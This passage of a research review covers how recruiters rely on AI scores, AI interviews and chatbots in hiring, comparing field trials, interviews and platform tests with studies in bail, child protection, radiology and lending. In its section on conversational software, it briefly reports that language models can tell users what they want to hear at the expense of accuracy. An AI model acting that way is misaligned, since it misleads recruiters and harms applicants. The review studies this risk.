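| Finalists | 140 | 70 |
| Passed, résumé screening only | 29% | 34% |
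| Passed, with AI interview | 46% | 54% |
| Difference in percentage points | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| Plausible range (95%) | 1 to 34 | −3 to 43 |

These figures count finalists who missed the interview as failures. The gains are large, but the ranges are very wide because few people reached the final interview. In the pipeline experiment, 19 of 35 finalists passed with the AI interview and 12 of 35 without it, a difference of seven people. The estimates rose to 28.7 and 26.2 points when Aka and colleagues adjusted for candidates' characteristics.

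The information experiment suggests how the report helped. Most shortlisted candidates had résumé scores close to the maximum, so the scores barely distinguished them. Recruiters who saw the report chose people whose résumé scores were 5.6 points lower on average, but who were 25 percentage points more likely to have a rating of at least "Mid-level" in every skill. The report also revealed exaggeration in the pipeline experiment, where about 21% of people who completed the interview had listed a required skill on their résumé that the AI rated "Not Familiar". An outside developer who checked 60 transcripts agreed with the AI on 96% of the skill ratings.

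Each recruiter in the information experiment worked with only one group of candidates, so if the recruiters who saw the reports were better at their jobs, that would have increased the difference. In the pipeline experiment, about 75% of those invited to the AI interview didn't complete it, so the interview also changed who was available to choose from. People who finish a 40-minute interview may want the job more. Five months later, 21% of those who completed the interview but failed it listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who never completed it.

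Aka and colleagues say that AI interviews are most useful for junior candidates. They base this on historical data, because both of their experiments covered only junior technical roles. Using records of 4,372 candidates for 183 roles, they trained models to predict who would pass the final interview. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who passed above a randomly chosen person who failed. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

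| | Without AI interview data | With AI interview data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior candidates | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| Other candidates | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.08 |

With the interview data, the model predicted junior candidates' results about as well as it predicted other candidates' results without that data. That makes sense if employers can learn much of the same information from a long work history as from an interview. But only 10% of the 497 junior candidates in the test had passed, so the result for juniors depends on about 50 people. The records also cover only candidates whom a recruiter had already advanced, and some hiring managers may have heard about the AI's report before deciding.

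The outcome in all of these studies is another person's judgement after an interview. That is better than no outcome, and the managers in the two experiments did not know which process each candidate had come through, but none of the data show how well the people hired did the job.

The AI interview also moved work from recruiters to applicants. Aka and colleagues estimate that in the pipeline experiment it saved recruiters 78 hours and took about 4,170 hours of applicants' time, or 53 hours for every hour saved.

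### An AI interviewer and 70,000 applications

A larger trial followed people into their jobs. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that fills customer service jobs in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 of these to a phone interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter. The rest could choose either type of interview.

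The AI only asked the questions. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the applicant's scores on a language and reasoning test before deciding whether to offer a job. The AI told applicants this at the start of the call.

Recruiters offered jobs to 9.73% of applicants in the AI group and 8.70% in the human group, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month, mostly because more of them received offers. But among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were still 6% more likely to be employed a month later, so the recruiters had not filled the extra places with people who quickly left. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

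The firm's recruiters had not expected this. In a survey after the trial, 48% predicted that applicants interviewed by the AI would be less likely to stay, and only 13% predicted they would be more likely to.

It is less clear why the AI interviews led to more offers. Jabarian and Henkel found that the AI covered more of the required topics and drew out more of the kinds of answers that were associated with job offers in human interviews. But only 42% of AI interviews met their standard for comprehensiveness, compared with 39% of human ones. Speed may also have mattered, since applicants could talk to the AI at any time and many were applying to competing firms that would hire them quickly. However, eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews.

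Recruiters also gave less weight to interview scores when the AI had conducted the interview, and relied more on the language test instead. They scored interviews from 1 to 3, and the researchers estimated how much a better score raised an applicant's chance of an offer. An increase of one standard deviation (roughly the typical gap between applicants) raised it by 9.1 percentage points when recruiters had conducted the interview themselves, and by 4.4 points when the AI had. Adjusting for the recruiter, the job and the applicant's background narrowed the difference, with increases of 10.0 and 7.1 points.

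This looks like mild algorithm aversion, but a simpler explanation is that recruiters learn more from speaking to an applicant than from reading a transcript. They would probably also give less weight to a colleague's interview than to their own. The trial can't separate distrust of AI from distrust of second-hand information because it had no group in which recruiters reviewed each other's interviews.

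Most applicants accepted the AI interviewer. About 5% of those assigned to it ended the call because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and another 7% had technical problems. Of those who could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI. The way the firm offered the choice may have encouraged this. Remote applicants who didn't reply to the invitation got a call from the AI, which explained how it worked and then asked which interviewer they wanted. Among people who applied in person and heard about the options from a recruiter, 69% chose the AI. Applicants who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores.

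All of this evidence comes from one firm, one country and one kind of job. In Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* (2026), Jabarian says that voice AI is probably best suited to structured roles with many applicants. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position at the firm in August 2025, after the trial had ended.

### How applicants and evaluators respond to AI scoring

Mallory Avery, Andreas Leibbrandt and Joseph Vecci have tested how applicants behave when they know that AI will assess them and how evaluators behave when they see its scores. In a trial reported in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (2024), they advertised a real web design job and told some applicants that AI would evaluate them and others that a hiring team would. Women were less likely than men to complete the application, but the gap was 36% smaller when applicants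 expected AI, because more women and fewer men completed it. Surveys suggested that more women did so partly because they expected less bias from AI than from people.

The researchers then asked professionals in the technology sector to rate the applications. These professionals rated women substantially lower than men when they could see names, but rated them equally when names were hidden. The gap also disappeared when they saw names together with the AI's scores. Combining the two experiments, Avery and colleagues estimate that using AI increased women's representation at the 90th percentile of the ratings by 160%.

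That result depends on the scores, because evaluators who use an AI score to correct their own bias may also adopt a bias in the score, as some of the laboratory experiments found. Avery and colleagues calculate that their tool would have to be substantially biased against women to leave them worse off than they would be without AI, but the evaluators in that setting were already biased against women. By contrast, the professionals in the European Commission's experiment favoured women when they had no AI.

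Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) ran a later trial of recorded interviews, in which applicants answer questions on video or audio without a live interviewer. For *A Brave New World of Hiring*, they advertised three technology jobs in the United States and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to different next steps.

| Next step | Share who completed it |
|---|---|
| Click a link to confirm interest | 85% |
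| Live online interview with a person | 68% |
| Recorded interview | 40% |

The live interview is a fairer comparison than the link, which takes almost no effort to click, but only 94 people were in the live interview group. The recorded interviews also deterred well-qualified applicants. Among people with a degree, 87% clicked the link to confirm their interest, but only 41% completed a recorded interview. Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete one.

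Some applicants read that AI would evaluate their recording, and others that people would. The two groups differed by only about 3 points, which could be due to chance. The recording itself, rather than the AI evaluator, apparently put most people off. In a separate survey experiment, participants thought recorded interviews were less fair than live ones and expected more competition, because they assumed the employer had invited more people.

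Four professional evaluators and a widely used commercial AI tool then scored 1,019 of the completed interviews on the same criteria. The AI, which used only the transcripts, gave higher scores to women and to Black and Hispanic applicants than the evaluators did. Shortlists based on its scores would have had a share of women over 10 percentage points higher. The researchers found most of the applicants on LinkedIn a year later. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the evaluators' at predicting who had a new job, who had moved out of unemployment and who held a senior position.

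Avery and colleagues conclude that the AI identified potential that people overlooked. But their data can't rule out that its scores predicted success partly because they influenced who was hired. Over 60% of the hundred largest American companies used the same interview platform, so some applicants may have got their new jobs after the same AI had scored them for another employer.

### Disparities that averages hide

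*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a vendor whose software recommends applicants based on how they play online games. The records cover about 3.4 million applicants and 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The data show how much a deployed tool's disparities can vary from one job to the next.

As a rule of thumb for detecting discrimination in hiring, American regulators divide a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. A ratio below 0.8 may call for investigation if it is also statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The ratios for Asian and Hispanic applicants were also above 0.8.

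When Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, however, 10.6% of the positions they could test fell below the standard for Black applicants and 5.3% for Asian applicants. Black applicants sent about a quarter of their applications to those positions. The share also varied by occupation; for Black applicants, it was 16.7% in computing and mathematics and 3.1% in sales.

For example, suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply for each of two jobs. For the first job, the software recommends 60 white and 40 Black applicants, a Black-to-white ratio of 0.67. For the second, it recommends 50 white and 60 Black applicants. Across both jobs, it recommends 110 white and 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.91, which obscures the disparity in the first job.

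*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, describes a similar result from an audit of a public employment service. In about 497,000 records, groups had equal outcomes overall, but disparities appeared by salary, by age, and for particular combinations of characteristics.

This is a problem for experiments that simulate bias at one or two fixed levels, as the résumé experiment did. With a tool like the one from pymetrics, a recruiter would find little disparity in most vacancies and a large disparity in a few. After many vacancies in which the tool seemed fair, reviewers might be slower to notice an exception, or might notice it more easily because it stands out. An experiment could test this by varying the direction and size of the bias from job to job.

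### Where field and laboratory results agree

In both settings, information from software changes which people recruiters choose. Most laboratory experiments on bias used equally qualified candidates, which left open whether recommendations also affect choices between candidates whose qualifications differ. In the field, the micro1 recruiters gave up some résumé quality, at least as the automatic score measured it, to get candidates with better AI ratings.

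Applicants' reactions to an AI evaluator are also similar. In the British experiment by Irlenbusch and colleagues, applications fell by about 3 to 5 percentage points when ChatGPT was the only evaluator. The 3-point difference between AI and human evaluation of recorded interviews is about the same size, though neither estimate is precise. The results for women differ between the two settings. In Britain, women seemed slightly more reluctant than men to face an AI evaluator, but they were more willing to apply for the web design job when they expected one. This may be because women in technology have more reason to expect bias from a human evaluator, but nobody has tested this directly.

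American job seekers strongly preferred human decision-makers when they compared hypothetical hiring systems, but most applicants in the Philippines chose the AI interviewer. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the applicants in the Philippines knew that a person would make the decision either way and that they could have their interview sooner if they chose the AI.

The studies differ most in how much the software helped. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment made only slightly better decisions with realistic tools than without them, and the Commission's professionals barely used their software. The micro1 recruiters' finalists, however, were much more likely to pass. One likely reason is that the laboratory tools mostly assessed information the recruiters could already see, while the AI interview gave them new information. McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring game also suggests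 that software helps most when it provides new information. The sample of finalists was small, though, so the true gain may be much smaller.

The Danish recruiters did better on bias than the lay participants in the résumé experiment, who reproduced the software's moderate bias almost unchanged. For jobs where the recruiters checked the list, the candidates they contacted were about half as far from parity as the software's top choices. But the recruiters could not see names or photographs, searched for additional candidates themselves, and chose about 23 people per job instead of three. Any of these differences could matter more than professional skill.

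None of these field studies measured over-reliance, because they had no ground truth for the applicants whom employers rejected. Researchers could plant errors in the tools' advice, as they do in the laboratory, but real people would lose job opportunities to unsuitable candidates. The evidence on how often recruiters accept bad advice comes almost entirely from experiments with invented applicants or no real job to fill.

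## Interviews and product tests: what hiring experiments leave out

Laboratory experiments reveal more about real hiring the more closely they resemble the job. Researchers can learn what the experiments leave out by asking recruiters how they work and trying the products they use. Both methods can suggest whether a missing feature would raise or lower reliance on the AI, but neither can measure by how much.

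### Decisions before the final decision

For their interview study, Surati and colleagues messaged 560 people who worked in American recruiting and had recently used generative AI to hire. Nineteen agreed to take part, and the researchers found three more through acquaintances and referrals. They interviewed the 22 on Zoom for about an hour each between September and December 2025. They asked participants to reconstruct their most recent hire, because people remember a specific event better than their general habits. The sample leaves out recruiters who avoid AI, so it can't show how common any practice is.

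Most interviewees said that they alone made the hiring decisions, but their descriptions of the work were less clear-cut. At the start of the process, one director of recruitment used AI to find patterns among people the company had talked to and turn those patterns into an ideal profile, a job description and an interview plan. Another had Google's Gemini transcribe a conversation with the hiring manager and write the interview questions and a scoring rubric, which needed little further work.

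One recruiter saw no need to double-check the applicants that the office's AI filter had removed. Another could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of applicants that an AI agent had approved, but still felt in control because the bot only followed instructions. A third had AI summarise each candidate's answers after the interview and put the summary in the file for the hiring manager. The full transcript was available, but people rarely read it.

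By the time the manager makes the "final" choice, software may have helped determine what the job requires, which candidates remain, what they were asked and which of their answers the manager reads.

The usual measures of reliance would miss most of this. One director's team used an AI-written rubric without reviewing it. Nobody noticed that the seventh item did not belong there, and the candidates' rankings suffered. The software had not recommended anyone, so there was no agreement rate to calculate. Researchers could measure this kind of influence by giving randomly chosen recruiters a rubric with an irrelevant item and comparing their rankings with everyone else's.

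The interviews are good evidence that AI is used at these early stages, but weak evidence that it changes who gets hired. Surati and colleagues did not observe any decisions, and a rubric that a recruiter barely edits may be close to what the recruiter would have written anyway. People are also poor judges of how much they rely on AI, as the European Commission's experiment showed.

### The same CV, scored again and again

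The campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, directly in January and February 2026 (*Humanless Resources*, 2026). Staff signed up as an employer and posted ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. Two staff members then applied with their own CVs, first sending one copy to each listing and then sending all ten copies to a single listing. They also applied with CVs that ChatGPT had written from their work history and the text of the advertisement.

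Both platforms gave different scores to identical CVs. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to separate an interview from a rejection. Both platforms also gave higher scores to the ChatGPT versions, even though those versions left out the names of employers and universities.

Talenteria let employers sort applicants by score automatically. According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), the testers set it to reject applicants who scored below 6 out of 10, interview those between 6 and 9, and make an offer to those above 9. Small random variations in score can easily change the outcome for applicants near a threshold. If an applicant's scores averaged 6.4 with a standard deviation of half a point, the software would reject them about one time in five. With the same variation, it would almost never reject someone who averaged 8.

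A recruiter would probably not notice the instability, because each applicant normally applies once and gets one score. Recruiters would therefore rely on the software no less, even though the instability would make its scores worse.

Both platforms presented the algorithm's assessment as the default. Talenteria also offered video interviews that AI conducted and scored. Recruiters who watched a recording and disagreed with the score could not change it.

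In its reply, Talenteria (2026) says that recruiters can now override match scores, that it has replaced OpenAI's GPT-4 generation of models with the GPT-5 family, and that the software now takes more specific criteria from the job description. It also points out that qualified people may weigh the same CV differently, a fair objection because Privacy International had no human reviewers for comparison. The tests also used only two people's work histories. No recruiter took part, so the tests show what kind of advice recruiters might get but not how they would use it.

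### Seven omissions and their likely direction

The table lists seven features of real recruiting that most hiring experiments lack.

| Missing from most experiments | Likely effect on reliance, compared with the laboratory | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants filtered out before anyone reads them | Higher, for rejections | Fairly good |
| Very large numbers of applications | Higher | Moderate |
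| Months of use with little feedback | Probably higher, especially for rejections | Weak |
| Employer policy and legal liability | Policy: higher. Liability: unclear | Weak |
| Colleagues and hiring managers | Probably higher | Weak |
| Applicants who write with AI | Mixed | Weak |
| Software that converses and argues | Unknown | Almost none |

### Applicants nobody reads

Participants in most experiments see every candidate. In *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found that no person looks at many real applicants. The ICO based the report on evidence from over 30 employers that volunteered to talk to it.

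Most of these employers believed that their software only supported human decisions, but the regulator frequently saw evidence that managers with many applications were unlikely to review the low scorers. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the same report, describes a tool that labelled candidates red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review all of the scores, but concentrated on the green candidates and rejected the red ones after a glance. The chapter also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

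The ICO's findings are the best evidence for any of the seven omissions, because the regulator looked at how employers used the tools instead of only asking for their opinions. But it did not conduct an audit or measure how many rejections no one reviewed. Employers that volunteer to talk to a regulator may also be more careful than others.

Experiments can seriously underestimate reliance if they leave out applications that the software rejects and the recruiter never reads. The ICO's *Key findings* chapter describes a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Suppose its software recommends 500 applicants, and a recruiter reads all 500 applications and advances only 100. The agreement rate for those 500 is 20%, which looks like strong algorithm aversion. But the recruiter also accepted 9,500 rejections without reading the applications, so the agreement rate for all applicants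 is 96%.

Skipping the low scorers may still be sensible, because reading 9,500 applications at three minutes each would take 475 hours. Reading a random sample of 100 would take five hours and give the employer a rough idea of how many good applicants the software rejects.

Unread rejections can also add up across employers. Fortune (2026) reports that pymetrics, whose records Bommasani and colleagues studied, stores applicants' game scores and reuses them for up to 330 days. Among people who applied to ten positions that used the software, 4% were rejected for all ten. If the ten decisions had been independent, each with a 45% chance of rejection, about 3 in 10,000 would have been. This comparison is rough because some positions are more selective than others, but Bommasani and colleagues also found significantly more repeated rejections than independent decisions would produce. An experiment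 with one employer and one decision can't measure this harm, even if it measures reliance perfectly.

### Volume, habit and feedback

Some laboratory tasks, such as Dell'Acqua's, are already fast, but participants don't face the hundredth application of the day or the temptation to stop reading. One person Surati and colleagues interviewed compared going through résumés by hand to reading a book, and would not do it.

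*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reviews research from other fields on why people miss the errors of automated systems. People find it hard to stay alert during long periods of passive monitoring, and productivity targets can reward them for accepting outputs quickly. Both problems should make people rely on these systems more at work than in a 25-minute experiment.

The effects of using AI for months are harder to predict. Recruiters who stop practising a skill may become less able to notice when the software is wrong. A junior recruiter in the interview study worried about being unable to do the job without ChatGPT. Another, who used it to write screening questions about unfamiliar technologies, compared the work to reading from a prompter. But some interviewees had learned from AI, including one who could now write a spreadsheet formula that ChatGPT had explained.

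Experience could also teach recruiters when to distrust the software, but only if they find out about its mistakes. They discover that a recommended applicant was unsuitable when the interview goes badly or the new hire soon leaves, but they almost never learn that a rejected applicant would have been excellent. They might therefore become more sceptical of the software's recommendations to interview someone while trusting its rejections as much as before. This is a guess, because none of the hiring experiments followed the same recruiters for months.

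### The employer, the law and colleagues

Participants in an experiment use the software because the researchers put it on the screen, whereas recruiters often use it because their employer wants them to. One interviewee's company had made it a corporate goal for the following year to use AI to be more productive, and had told each department to look for ways to do so. Recruiters who are told to use software don't necessarily have to follow its recommendations, but the Commission's interviewees tended to defer to company policy, so an employer's endorsement probably raises reliance.

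Legal liability could have the opposite effect. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2026) explains that British law treats a decision as solely automated unless a person has the authority, discretion and competence to change it before it takes effect. Clicking "reject" on a low score doesn't meet that standard. Employers can still let software decide alone, but they must provide safeguards, such as a way for applicants to contest the decision.

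Knowing this may not make recruiters check more. Most of the employers in the ICO's report thought they already had enough human involvement, so the law gave them little reason to change. The responsibility notice in the Graz dashboard experiment had no detectable effect on checking. Liability might even increase reliance, if recruiters think that following a score is easier to defend in court than overruling it. Nobody has tested this with recruiters who could face a claim.

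Real recruiters also work with other people, who can catch mistakes or pass them on. The director whose team used the faulty rubric eventually spotted the problem. But a hiring manager who receives an AI summary from a recruiter may assume the recruiter has checked it, while the recruiter assumes the manager will read the transcript if anything matters. Reliance on the AI would then be higher than if either of them worked alone. The Philippine trial provides some evidence against this, since recruiters gave less weight to interview scores when they had not conducted the interview themselves.

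### Applicants who write with AI

Researchers usually write all the résumés in an experiment the same way, so participants have no reason to wonder whether a candidate used ChatGPT. Many of the interviewees wondered about this constantly. They had become suspicious of résumés that matched the job too well, and one treated bold words as a warning sign.

This could both reduce and increase recruiters' reliance on the software. Privacy International's tests suggest that software may give higher scores to the polished writing that recruiters distrust. Talenteria says that it does not intentionally favour AI-written CVs, but that a CV closely tailored to the advertisement may score higher because it contains more matching terms. A recruiter who knows this has a good reason to discount high scores. But interviewees also said that AI had made applying so easy that they received many more irrelevant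 applications, which pushed them towards automatic filtering. Recruiters will therefore probably rely less on the software to judge high-scoring applicants and more to filter out low-scoring ones.

Less reliance might not make decisions better or fairer. Some interviewees who no longer trusted résumés turned to gut instinct and "vibe checks" instead, and one worried about how much bias this introduced. Researchers could study the problem by writing each work history in a plain and a polished version, assigning the versions at random, and varying which one the software recommends.

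### Software that answers back

A chatbot's answer depends on the recruiter's question, while a score stays the same whatever the recruiter thinks of it. Interviewees asked AI to summarise a candidate's experience with large clients, list everything said about pay, or explain a technical job description in simple terms. Few described using AI to produce scores, and none explicitly mentioned using it to score interviews. Most experiments have therefore tested a kind of advice that was not central to these recruiters' work, although scores were common among the British employers.

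Conversation with the software could make people rely on it more if its arguments are good. One interviewee had not wanted to hire an applicant because a colleague already knew her, but reconsidered after ChatGPT shortlisted her, and hired her. The applicant had also done very well on a take-home test, so it is unclear how much ChatGPT affected the decision.

In a conversation, the software could also adapt its answers to the recruiter's opinion. Surati and colleagues cite research that language models can give users the answers they want at the expense of accuracy. A recruiter who asks "Isn't she too junior for this?" may get a list of reasons why she is. The recruiter's final decision would then match the software's answer, and a study using agreement rates would count this as reliance, even though the recruiter already held that opinion. This would resemble selective adherence, except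 that the software would be selecting the advice to suit the recruiter.

To separate the two, researchers would have to record the recruiter's judgement before the conversation and ask the software about the same candidate in neutral words. They could then see which assessment had moved towards the other. None of the hiring experiments covered so far has done this, so even the direction of the effect is unknown.

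### What carries over to the language models of 2026

The advice in most of these experiments was scripted or came from much simpler software, such as the Commission's random forests.

Experiments on how people respond to a fixed score or ranking should also apply to scores and rankings from a language model, because a recommendation on a screen looks the same whatever produced it. The résumé experiment's main result, that people rely on a recommendation to choose between similar candidates, doesn't depend on the technology.

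Findings that depend on the advice itself are less likely to carry over. The biases of the three document-ranking models used in the résumé experiment are a poor guide to those of a current language model. Research on highlighted words and bar charts may not apply to explanations in fluent prose, which could be more persuasive without being more accurate. If newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, recruiters will probably check them less, as Dell'Acqua's theory predicts. Hiring may not improve, because a model that writes better summaries is not necessarily better at predicting who will do the job well.

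The products also change faster than researchers can study them. Talenteria releases a new version about once a month, so what a recruiter or researcher learns about where the software tends to go wrong may be out of date a few weeks later. Tests like Privacy International's are simple enough to repeat after every major update. Experiments on how people respond to the software's advice take longer but should stay useful for longer, so it makes sense to study the advice and the response separately.

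### A more realistic experiment

A framework by Gaube and colleagues, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar, is a practical starting point for adding some of what hiring experiments leave out. It distinguishes the people who do a task with AI from those who oversee it, though one person can do both. It describes three kinds of oversight: real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs; systemic oversight, in which someone monitors the software's performance across many cases and can have it retrained or stopped; and compliance oversight, in which someone enforces legal and contractual rules.

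The hiring example is an invented system that scores recorded interviews from 0 to 100. It transcribes the applicant's answers, and then a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants rates the transcript. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for people whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower an applicant's score. A hiring manager sees a warning when the audio or transcript looks unreliable, and can ignore the score. A technician watches for differences between groups, and compliance officers judge whether a reported problem is a fairness issue.

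Most hiring experiments include only the manager and usually leave out the warning. Researchers could build the whole example, with actors recording the same answers twice, once with clear sound and once with poor sound. Since the answers are identical, any difference in the scores is an error. Researchers would then have ground truth without needing to know who would have been good at the job.

Recruiters could then review several hundred recordings over a few weeks. They would have a daily target, and low-scoring applicants' recordings would be hidden unless a recruiter chose to open them. The researchers would randomly assign which recruiters got the audio warning and which had a technician's support. The main outcome would be the share of wrongly marked-down applicants whom someone put back into consideration.

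The design could also test whether two overseers each leave the checking to the other, a risk that Gaube and colleagues noticed when they worked through the hiring example. If recruiters opened fewer low-scoring recordings after learning that a compliance officer would also review the results, the second check would have weakened the first. So far this is only a plausible concern. The framework is for planning and documenting oversight, and they did not test whether using it catches more errors.

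### In defence of simple experiments

Adding realism makes an experiment either larger or harder to interpret. Testing every combination of the seven omitted factors, with each either present or absent, would require 128 versions of the experiment. If researchers instead added all seven at once and reliance rose, they could not tell which factors caused the increase.

Field data have the same problem. In both the Danish and the Philippine studies, more than one explanation fitted the recruiters' behaviour. But in the résumé experiment, the researchers assigned the recommendations at random, so they could be confident that the recommendations had changed the shortlists.

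Researchers may have little choice but to use less realistic evidence. Bommasani and colleagues say they are the only group to have studied deployed hiring algorithms independently and at scale, and suggest that governments may have to step in before others can get the data. If researchers waited for realistic evidence, vendors would largely decide what they could study.

This is a good reason to use simple experiments to test whether something can influence recruiters, but a weaker reason to use their results to predict what will happen at a particular company. Sometimes a feature of real hiring that an experiment leaves out would change only the size of an effect, but sometimes it would remove the effect altogether. The error warning in Graz led students to open more pages about ten applicants, all of whom were on the dashboard. The same warning would not help an applicant whom the software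 had already rejected, because the recruiter would never see the application.

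## Which findings hold in medicine, courts, lending and child welfare

Researchers have tested AI advice on radiologists, judges, lenders, fraud analysts and child-protection workers, sometimes during their real work. A finding from hiring that also appears in these fields probably reflects how people use advice in general. Otherwise, something about hiring, or how researchers study it, must explain the difference.

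### Four ways in which tasks differ

Fields such as medicine are too broad for this comparison. Medicine includes both diagnosing cancer and annotating doctors' notes, as Lai and colleagues point out, and a result from one may not apply to the other. They suggest comparing tasks on four dimensions instead:

- Risk is the harm that a wrong decision can do. Experiments on high-risk topics often have only artificial stakes, because the decisions affect no real patient or defendant.
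- Required expertise is the training a person needs to do the task well. Knowing how AI systems work is a separate skill, which an excellent doctor may lack.
- Subjectivity is the extent to which people can reasonably disagree about the right answer.
- The AI may imitate a judgement that people already make well, or it may predict something that people cannot see for themselves.

Here is a rough placement of hiring and four other tasks:

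| Task | Harm from a mistake | Training | Agreement on the right answer | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening job applicants | Lost job, poor hire | Some | Low | Imitates recruiters or predicts performance |
| Reading chest X-rays | Missed disease, needless treatment | Years | Fairly high | Predicts disease, but often learns from experts' labels |
| Setting bail | Needless jail, new crime | Years | High for the prediction, low for the decision | Predicts missed hearings and new crimes |
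| Approving loans | Lost money, refused credit | Some | High | Predicts repayment |
| Screening child-protection calls | Abused child, needless investigation | Considerable | Low | Predicts later danger |

Bail has two entries for agreement because two judges could both think a defendant has a 20% chance of missing a hearing and still disagree about whether to release him.

A recommendation should be able to change a close decision in any of these tasks, because the person only has to be unsure, but the size of the effect may differ. Lay people choosing among equally good résumés made shortlists that matched severely biased advice about 90% of the time. That figure is a poor guide to what judges do, because judges have years of training, see cases that differ from one another, and may have to answer publicly for a bad decision. Results about accuracy should carry over most easily between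 bail and lending, where later events show whether a release or a loan was a mistake.

The four dimensions leave out two important differences between tasks. Recruiters choose among applicants for a limited number of places, whereas radiologists and judges usually take one case at a time, so findings about shortlists and rankings have no obvious counterpart in a courtroom. Tasks also differ in how much the person knows that the AI does not, which explains much of why findings differ between fields.

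### A judge who saw the scores in half the cases

The best test of whether advice changes court decisions comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person until trial, and on what terms. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) studied the effect of giving the judge the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores based on age and criminal history, but not gender or race. It rates the risk of a missed court date and of a new crime from 1 to 6, and flags a risk of violence.

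Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge a printout with the scores and a recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. The paper covers 1,891 cases from the first year, and the percentages below come from its counts.

| | Without scores | With scores |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signed promise to return | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Smaller cash bail (under about $1,000) | 14.0% | 13.7% |
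| Larger cash bail | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Later missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| Later committed a new crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| Later committed a new violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The scores barely changed the overall pattern of decisions. With about 945 cases in each group, the trial could have missed a shift of up to about four percentage points in the use of cash bail, but not an effect as large as the one in the résumé experiment.

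One likely reason is that the judge already knew a lot from the sworn police account in every case and from lawyers, who sometimes added details about the person's job, family or record. The judge also saw the scores in every second case, and may have learned to weigh criminal history the same way in cases without a printout. That would shrink the measured difference even if the scores had changed the judge's habits.

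These data were preliminary, but later work has reached similar conclusions. A follow-up analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024), found that the recommendations did not make cash bail decisions more accurate. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It also finds large gaps in what researchers know about how judges' responses vary.

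### Mistaken scores at a child-protection hotline

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of suspected child abuse or neglect needs an investigation, and a tool gives them a risk score. For a time, a software fault made the tool miscalculate some of the scores. Experimenters can't deliberately introduce such errors into advice about real children. In a 2020 paper, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied the screeners' decisions from that period.

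The screeners changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding some scores required a supervisor's approval. They did much better than the French recruitment professionals did when an algorithm backed the weaker applicant.

The screeners probably did better because they had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so a badly wrong score would often conflict with something they knew. The French professionals had only the applications. The screeners' success may not extend to ordinary errors. A fault can produce an absurd score, but a score that is wrong because the future is hard to predict usually looks reasonable.

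### Two years with the same tool

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists and over 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The study followed radiologists for months, which none of the hiring experiments did with recruiters.

At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the software flagged. By the second year, they rejected 12%. This fits the expectation that reliance grows with use, but it has at least two possible explanations: the radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have checked less carefully. Less careful checking would be worrying because each radiologist's monthly workload nearly doubled, although patient mortality did not change. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers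 would need an independent record of which flagged clots were real.

Individual radiologists also varied widely around the average. Some rejected half of the flagged clots, and others accepted nearly all. An employer who tests a hiring tool on five recruiters could therefore be badly misled about how the other fifty will use it.

### The same experiment in hiring and lending

The European Commission's experiment is a rare direct comparison of two fields. Besides the HR professionals, it included 705 people who worked in banking. Both groups chose between pairs of the same applicants on the same kind of screen, with a generic model, a fair model or no AI.

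The hiring and lending tasks differed only in the outcome. The HR professionals earned more if the person they hired had solved many sums. The bankers played what economists call a trust game. They lent an applicant 100 points, which grew to 300, and the applicant could send back any amount. Gaudeul and colleagues report that applicants sent back 108 points on average.

| | Hiring: sums solved | Lending: points repaid |
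|---|---|---|
| Applicants chosen without AI | 59.1 | 109.1 |
| Chosen with the generic model | 59.9 | 109.8 |
| Recommended by the generic model | 64.8 | 119.8 |
| Chosen with the fair model | 59.9 | 107.2 |
| Recommended by the fair model | 61.2 | 114.9 |

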